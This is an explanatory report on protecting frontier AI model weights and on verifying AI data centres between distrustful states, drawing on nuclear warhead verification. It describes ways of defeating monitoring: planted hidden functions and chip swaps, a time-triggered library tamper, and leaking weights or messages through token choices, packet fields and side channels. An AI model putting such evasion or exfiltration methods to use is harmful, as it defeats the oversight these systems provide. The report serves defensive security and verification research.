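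These rules make training across several sites much harder. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, no network may link two enclaves directly, and any transfer too large for the limit must go on encrypted drives. A courier who brought a one-terabyte drive once a day would deliver an average of 11.6 megabytes per second, whereas machines that train a model together normally exchange data continuously. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by drive as a speculative option for reinforcement learning and ask for better ideas.

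### What today's accelerators lack

An SL5 accelerator would have to protect the weights even if the host is compromised or someone attacks the chip. It would need its own hardware identity, memory the host cannot access, encrypted connections to other accelerators, and tamper protection wherever data are unencrypted during computation.

Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short in three ways. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment in the CPU, so an attacker who breaks the CPU's protection can also break the accelerator's. Vendors also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and no current product prevents composition attacks. The physical attack by Chuang and colleagues shows that the first two gaps are serious.

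Chip makers have to design such features in before manufacturing begins, and this takes years, so buyers who want them by 2028 or 2029 would have to negotiate early. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will exist in time. Even if they do, the accelerator would accept any firmware signed by its manufacturer, so the manufacturer would remain in the trusted computing base. Buyers would also test only a sample of chips before accepting a delivery.

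### Would anyone be able to do research there?

An AI company might reasonably object that these rules would make it lose to competitors. Researchers try many ideas that fail, and reviewing every script would take more effort than most scripts are worth. Thiergart herself made much of the same argument, saying that the strict separation of information used in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be practical, and that government security clearances take too long.

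Under the draft, the strictest rules apply only inside the enclaves. Elsewhere on the air-gapped network, people and AI models can run code that humans have not fully reviewed, in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. These machines are mainly intended for automated research, in which a protected model writes experiments and the machines run them.

Running experiments outside the enclave works well for small models, or for new training methods that don't need the protected weights. It helps people who study or fine-tune the protected model much less, because they have to work inside the enclave. The results of the outside experiments may also be algorithmic secrets short enough that a bandwidth limit can't protect them. A company would gain speed by doing more work outside the enclaves, but it would then rely on the air gap and staff vetting to protect the secrets from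 that work.

Running a finished model fits within such rules more easily than developing one, because the software can stay fixed. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes starting with small government pilot sites that support inference but not the main training run. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) develops the inference-only idea, with minimal fixed software, formal methods for the most critical parts, and data diodes, which physically let data travel in only one direction. RAND recommends such centres for national security and emergency response, but acknowledges that fixed software and limited connectivity make them unsuitable for general use.

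### Gateways that carry only tokens

An inference site also needs a gateway, where prompts enter and answers leave. The smaller and simpler it is, the less an attacker can do with it. PyTorch describes a working gateway called SMG that divides the work in nearly the right way, although its developers built it for speed. SMG converts text to tokens, processes images, keeps the chat history and runs tools, all outside the inference engine. It sends the engine tokens and gets tokens back. If the engine ran in an enclave, most of that complicated code could stay outside it. However, the two halves of SMG communicate through gRPC, a general-purpose protocol with a lot of code of its own, and a version built for security should use something much simpler.

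Luis Cosio, a member of the SL5 Task Force's technical staff, has described more radical designs. He wrote on Hacker News, as luiscosio, that his group was prototyping air-gapped or very low-bandwidth gateways that use channels such as serial cables, light or sound. He also pointed to a project at SPAR, a research mentoring programme, on constrained and minimal inference pathways. Cosio says the aim is to think about much more dangerous future models rather than to offer something practical for today's models.

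For plain text, speed may be a smaller obstacle than that suggests. A common serial connection runs at 115,200 bits per second, or about 11,500 bytes or 2,900 tokens per second. It could serve nearly 60 people at 50 tokens a second each, while copying out a terabyte would take about 2.75 years. It would be too slow for an agent that has to send images or large files. Another user in the discussion objected that anyone who can query a model already has indirect access to it. A narrow channel slows down an attacker who collects answers to train a copy, but it can't block those answers without also blocking legitimate ones.

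### What has been built by late 2026

| Requirement | Stage reached | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Approved-software lists and signed code | In routine use | Reviewing a stack as large and changeable as an AI server |
| Protected CPUs and GPUs with a minimal operating system | NVIDIA offers a reference design | Physical and composition attacks |
| Gateway that exchanges only tokens with the engine | Built for speed | A simple protocol and a security review |
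| Accelerator that checks sequences of operations | Research design | Commercial chips |
| Serial, optical or audio gateways | Prototyping under way | Use with today's models |
| Weight enclave with an outbound limit | Draft requirement | An agreed limit, and suitable accelerators |
| Inference centre with data diodes | Published design | Detailed engineering and a pilot site |

RAND says its inference centres could be built today with proven technologies, while the SL5 draft finds that the accelerators aren't ready. The two positions are closer than they seem, because RAND's centre would do a narrower job, running finished models behind strict physical and network barriers. But RAND also calls for detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is still untested.

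Official guidance is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, mentions limiting the rate of incoming and outgoing data as an option for high-security sites. It lays the groundwork for later guidelines and does not set a limit.

For now, the SL5 draft would let a company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit its facility. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions because it may give less assurance than government accreditation. An agency official who refuses a system does not work for the supplier trying to sell it, but a chief security officer who refused accreditation would be delaying their own employer's most valuable project.

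## What can be verified when neither side trusts the other's equipment?

Rival governments can build equipment that checks an agreed fact about a secret object and reveals almost nothing else, but they have not yet built any that both sides trust. Weapons laboratories have worked on such equipment for nuclear warheads for more than thirty years, and have produced working prototypes but no widely accepted device. A detailed design for AI data centres needs no jointly trusted chip. Some of its parts exist, but nobody has built the whole system.

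### One green light

A warhead gives off gamma rays. The number of rays at each energy, called the gamma spectrum, depends on which radioactive materials the warhead contains, how much of each, and how they fit together. An inspector could use the spectrum to confirm that an object is a real warhead before the host dismantles it. But the spectrum would also help the inspector work out the weapon's design, so no host will hand it over.

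The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures a warhead, analyses the result internally and shows only a pass or a fail. Its weakness is that observers can't tell from the result whether the device measured anything. In their talk *Vintage Verification*, Kütt and Glaser (2017) quote a Russian weapons expert who watched a demonstration at a US laboratory: "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it."

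Both sides have to trust the device, and Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* describes a process for each. In host certification, the host makes sure that the equipment is safe to use near its weapons and will not reveal secrets. In inspector authentication, the inspector makes sure that the equipment reports accurately and that nobody has tampered with it. According to Brotz, both processes confirm that the equipment has the agreed functions and no others. This is stricter than the aviation rule on innocuity, which lets harmless extras stay.

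Either side could benefit from a hidden function in the device. The host could add one that turns the light green at a chosen moment, which would let it present a fake and keep the real warhead. The inspector could learn the warhead's design by adding one that stores the spectrum or encodes it in the delay before the light comes on. Whichever side takes the device apart to look for hidden functions could also add its own.

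The host usually has the better opportunity to tamper with inspection equipment. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of New START, the US-Russian treaty that ran until 2026. Inspectors had to send their equipment 30 days ahead, the host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it while they watched, and it stayed in the host's building between uses. These rules were tolerable because the treaty allowed only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Confirming that a warhead is genuine takes a more complicated instrument.

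Once both sides trust one copy of an instrument's software, they can check later copies by comparing hashes. Establishing trust in that first copy is harder. Brotz proposes comparing each stage of the design with the one before, from the written requirements to the circuit diagram to the finished board. He acknowledges that these comparisons will leave some doubt, and that many of the tools for them don't exist. To test a tool, one team could secretly add functions to a design and count how many another team's tool finds.

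### Checking a warhead with an Apple IIe

Most information barriers became too complicated to inspect. One US system ran Windows XP. Sandia National Laboratories' Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), from around 2000, used a processor with about four million transistors. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a simpler barrier built from an Apple IIe home computer. Its 6502 processor, a 1970s design, has 4,237 transistors, or about 3,500 according to Kütt and Glaser's earlier talk.

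They chose old hardware for two reasons. A slow processor with little memory has hardly any room for hidden functions, and a chip designer in the 1970s had no reason to plant a back door for a measurement that nobody had thought of yet. Enthusiasts have also photographed the 6502 and reconstructed its whole circuit, so it may be the best understood processor in existence.

The device works as follows:

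1. A crystal gives off a flash for each gamma ray that hits it, and a circuit board sorts the flashes into 256 energy channels.
2. The measurement stops after 262,144 gamma rays, which should take two to three minutes.
3. The computer finds a known peak, produced by thorium welding rods around the detector, and uses it to correct the energy scale.
4. It merges the 256 channels into 12 broad bins.
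5. It compares the bins with a template, recorded earlier from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might pick that warhead at random from a deployed missile.

The comparison is a standard statistical test,

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the measured count in bin i and Tᵢ is the template's count. An invented example with three bins shows how it behaves.

| Bin | Template | Genuine object | Adds to χ² | Altered object | Adds to χ² |
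|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low energy | 400 | 410 | 0.25 | 360 | 4 |
| Medium energy | 100 | 95 | 0.25 | 140 | 16 |
| High energy | 100 | 95 | 0.25 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 600 | 0.75 | 600 | 20 |

If the two sides had agreed on a limit of 10, the genuine object would pass and the altered one would fail, even though both gave off the same total.

Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source to represent a warhead, and the same source with a little caesium nearby to represent a fake. They measured each 150 times, and the scores fell into two clearly separate groups. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, small enough for a reviewer to read in full.

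The experiment shows that a 1-megahertz computer can do the arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that the device could recognise real warheads, because the "genuine" object was the same one used to make the template. Warheads of the same type differ in age and manufacture, so the limit would have to be looser, which would leave more room for cheating. The device must also store the template, which is secret, between inspections.

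A reader's comment on Hackaday (2018), a website for electronics enthusiasts, raised the more basic objection that a modern processor with its own storage could fit inside a 6502 chip, collect extra data and go unnoticed in an X-ray. This is plausible because the smallest features of a 6502 are about 600 times as large as those of chips made in 2017. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) also lists swapping a chip inside its package among the attacks that no single inspection technique can rule out.

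Even if a chip's original designers were innocent, someone could later swap it for a compromised one. Kütt and Glaser recognised this problem and suggested X-ray microscopy, forensic dating, tracing the chip's ownership or testing its logic. Logic tests would probably miss a hidden function that only a secret trigger activates. Random selection looks more promising. Suppose the host supplies 20 chips, and the inspector picks one at random to use and has the other 19 cut open and examined under a microscope. A host that had swapped one chip would have a 19 in 20 chance of being caught, provided that the microscope reveals the swap. The prototype's other components, such as the chip that digitises the detector's signal, would need the same check.

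### A classifier that never stores the spectrum

The Apple IIe holds the spectrum in memory while it works, so a fault or a hidden function could still leak it. *Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification* (Komkov, Hecht and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network, developed at Sandia, that does not store the spectrum.

The detector sorts gamma rays into 8,127 energy channels. Each channel has its own fixed set of weights, one for each number in a small memory called the buffer. When a gamma ray arrives, the device adds that channel's weights to the buffer and forgets the gamma ray. At the end, a second network reads the buffer and decides whether the source is weapons-grade. Each number in the buffer is then

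aⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ + b

where xᵢ is the number of gamma rays in channel i, wᵢⱼ is that channel's weight for buffer number j, and b is a constant. This running sum comes out the same as if the device had collected the whole spectrum first, so the researchers could train the network on ordinary spectra.

A toy version has three channels, with weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and a buffer of two numbers that starts at (0, 0). One gamma ray in each of the first two channels brings the buffer to (2, 2). So do two gamma rays in the third channel, so the buffer alone cannot show which happened.

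Komkov and colleagues trained the network to classify sources correctly while making the spectrum hard to reconstruct. They used 72,857 simulated spectra, a tenth of them for checks during training, and tested the result on another 8,096. The weapons-grade examples were plutonium and highly enriched uranium inside random layers of shielding, and did not use real weapon designs. The others were mixtures of medical, industrial and natural isotopes, along with lower grades of uranium and plutonium. The best version, with 1,024 numbers in its buffer, was 86% accurate, compared with 89% for a network without the buffer.

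Secrecy therefore reduced accuracy by only three percentage points, but neither network is accurate enough for a treaty. If the 86% accuracy applied equally to both classes, the device would reject 140 of every 1,000 genuine warheads and accept 140 of every 1,000 fakes. Accuracy could be lower on real measurements, because the simulated spectra had no random counting noise and all had the same natural background. The task might be easier, though, if a treaty device had to recognise only a few known types of warhead.

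The evidence for secrecy is also incomplete. The researchers used a standard mathematical method to reconstruct spectra from the buffer and showed many of them to human analysts, who could not identify any. They left a rigorous proof of irreversibility for later work.

Their reconstruction method assumes nothing about what a spectrum should look like, but a spy would know a lot about that. In the toy version, someone who knows that the warhead's materials never emit in the third channel can tell that (2, 2) means one gamma ray in each of the other two. A real attacker could simulate thousands of plausible warheads, run each through the same weights and see which result came closest to the stolen buffer. The attacker would probably have the weights, since both sides need to inspect them. The buffer's thousand or so numbers may well be enough to identify a design, because a simple model of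 a warhead has far fewer unknowns. The inspector is never supposed to see the buffer, so the difficulty of reconstructing a spectrum from it is best regarded as a second line of defence in case the device leaks.

The buffer does little to help inspectors authenticate the device. Its first layer alone has more than 8 million weights (8,127 × 1,024), while a 6502 can address only 65,536 bytes of memory, so the device would need the kind of modern chip that Kütt and Glaser were trying to avoid. Whoever trains the network could also plant a backdoor in it. The training data contain no secrets, so the two sides could at least agree on the random numbers the training starts from and repeat it together.

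### Checking a detector after the host has had it

Vavrek and colleagues propose a way to check whether the host has tampered with an inspector's detector. It adapts fuzz testing, in which programmers feed a program random inputs to see whether it crashes. Before handing over the detector, the inspector measures a harmless source under many secret, random settings. After getting it back, the inspector repeats the measurements with the same settings and compares the spectra. Radioactive decay is random, so the spectra never match exactly, and the test raises an alarm only if they differ by more than chance would explain.

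In one trial, the researchers played a host who knew the inspection would take place between 2 and 3 pm. They altered a function in numpy, a library that the measuring program uses, so that it duplicated 10% of the gamma rays during that hour. A host could then remove a tenth of the material from a weapon and still pass. A hash of the measuring program would have stayed the same, because the change was in the library.

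But the random settings included the system clock, which Vavrek and colleagues varied between 1 and 4 pm. About a third of the tests fell in the attacker's hour, and 38 of the 100 tests raised an alarm, compared with none on the untouched system. A second attack, which shifted the total count towards the expected number, raised 70 alarms in 100 tests. For that trial, the researchers had to double the alarm threshold, probably because the detector had drifted. Even then, the untouched system produced one very large difference, which may have been a start-up fault, so a host could reasonably dispute an accusation based on a single alarm like that.

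The attacks were easy to trigger by chance, but others could be much harder to find. If the clock settings ranged over a whole year and the attack lasted one minute, 100 tests would have about a 0.02% chance of hitting it. An attack that waits for the spectrum of weapons-grade plutonium would never start during tests with caesium, which the researchers used. Inspectors could test with uranium and plutonium instead, but these are much harder to use.

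Fuzz testing is also poorly suited to information barriers, as Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge, because a device that outputs between one and six bits gives the inspector very little to compare. The host may also refuse to return a machine that has measured a warhead. Kütt and Glaser assume in their talk that the inspector never gets it back.

### A data centre with no jointly trusted chip

An AI data centre presents the same dilemma with far more data. The host's secrets are its weights, its training data and its customers' messages, and the inspector wants to know that the site runs only approved models for permitted purposes. Cankaya (2026) proposes a system to address this dilemma in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper published in June by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cankaya assumes that the prover, who owns the site,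 and the verifier are hostile states, each working with all of its own companies.

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up trying to build a complex chip that both sides trust. In one experiment, researchers hid a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal. Trusted execution environments don't solve the problem either, because the prover controls the hardware. In Cankaya's design, each side relies on its own computers, and both sides have to inspect only simple analogue parts. The main one is the fibre splitter, which can be just two strands of glass fused together so that light from one continues into both.

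The system would work as follows:

1. The prover puts a group of AI servers inside a guarded boundary. The only connections to the outside are optical fibres that the verifier monitors.
2. A network tap on each fibre hashes everything that crosses. The tap has fixed circuits and no software, and it does not interpret the data.
3. Only the hashes go to the verifier. A splitter gives the prover a copy, so the prover can recompute the hashes and see that nothing else is leaving.
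4. The prover passes the hashes through its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the light or its timing. Another splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the hashes have not changed.
5. The prover keeps the original data, along with a record of what each stretch of traffic was.
6. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching data to an isolated room inside its own data centre.
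7. The room contains at least three small computer clusters. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, runs the model again and looks for forbidden uses.
8. If the clusters agree, a very short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation starts.

The hashes prevent the prover from inventing an innocent explanation afterwards, because invented data would not match them.

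Rerunning a large model takes powerful GPUs, which are too complex for the verifier to trust. Cankaya therefore proposes that a small trusted computer give the inputs to an untrusted GPU, withhold the prover's reported answer, and then compare it with the GPU's answer. He argues that a compromised GPU could pass only by doing the calculation correctly. That may be too strong, because the prover supplies the inputs and could hide the expected answer in a prompt, where a compromised GPU could be designed to find it.

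The number of random checks needed to catch cheating does not depend on how many GPUs the site has. If a fraction p of requests break the rules, n random checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a state cheats on one request in 10,000 and the verifier checks 1,000 a day. The chance of catching it is about 10% on any one day and 95% over 30 days. Cankaya relies on this to deter cheating, because a cheat has to avoid detection every time. He would replace the isolated rooms with zero-knowledge proofs if those become efficient enough.

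### What has been tested

| Part | Evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | In commercial use; Frankfurt's stock exchange recorded its traffic with 60 devices | Resistance to attack by a rival state |
| Device that removes hidden messages | Research prototype on a programmable switch; treaty version simulated in Python | A version built into fixed circuits |
| Exact re-execution | Cankaya reproduced the results of a 4-billion-parameter model in software | Speed, and training runs |
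| Duplicate checkers | Aircraft, railways and spacecraft use them to catch faults | Tests with computers from rival states |
| AI inspectors that look for forbidden uses | A demonstration that told training from inference, using data such as power and memory use | Judging content, and resisting deliberate deception |
| Complete system | Design only | A prototype, and attempts to break it |

The prover could smuggle out the results of forbidden work in ordinary traffic, because network packets contain some arbitrary numbers that it could choose to spell out a message. Cankaya and colleagues' device would remove hidden messages by overwriting these numbers with random ones and sending the packets on a fixed schedule. If either side picked the random numbers alone, it could use them to send its own messages. So each side commits to a number, both reveal them, and the device combines them. If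 the numbers are 0110 and 1010, the result is 1100, with a 1 wherever they differ. The result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly.

A prover could leak far more data through the model's answers than by faking hardware failures, which could send only about 1,000 bits a day. If the re-execution has to tolerate small rounding differences, the prover can choose between almost equally likely tokens and hide about 0.1 bits in each. A site with 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-execution would prevent most of this leakage.

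The Python simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. The research prototype on a switch has reached that speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a progress tracker from the engineering company Amodo Design that shows problems outside the algorithms. The tracker rates the security of re-execution servers, the installation of taps and physical audits as "not on track", and nobody has started trying to break the re-execution step. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, judged that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years, but only with serious effort.

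### How the design could fail

False alarms may be a bigger problem than missed cheating. Suppose the software that looks for forbidden uses wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000, and a state cheats on one request in 10,000. With 1,000 checks a day, the verifier gets about one false alarm a day and one real alarm every ten days. The cheating state can then blame each real alarm on a software error, just as it can blame rounding differences when it fails a statistical check. Cankaya acknowledges that a technical fault could also cause a mismatch and that the two sides need an agreed procedure for finding the cause, but he does not supply one. Checking whether a model is on an approved list takes much less judgement than deciding what its answers are for, so a first agreement would be safer if it relied on the list.

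The isolated room would worry the prover most. It puts the verifier's programmable computers next to the prover's weights and customer data, and Cankaya accepts that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The verifier could, for instance, program its cluster to disagree deliberately to send one bit, so the two sides would have to limit how many such faults they tolerate. The designers of TRIS faced a similar conflict. In their manual, they put the protection of secrets first and concluded that the host must supply the equipment, which makes the inspector's job harder.

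The prover's servers might also communicate by radio, by sound or through the power lines. Cankaya aims to use filters and jamming to keep these channels below a few thousand bits a second, but doesn't expect to block them completely. Like the outbound limit on a weight enclave, this cap would stop a state from copying out a secret model but not from asking it short questions. At 1,000 bits a second, a 500-character answer would take four seconds.

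All these checks apply only to data centres the verifier knows about. Cankaya leaves the search for undeclared sites out of his design, although a government that wanted to train a forbidden model would have good reason to use one.
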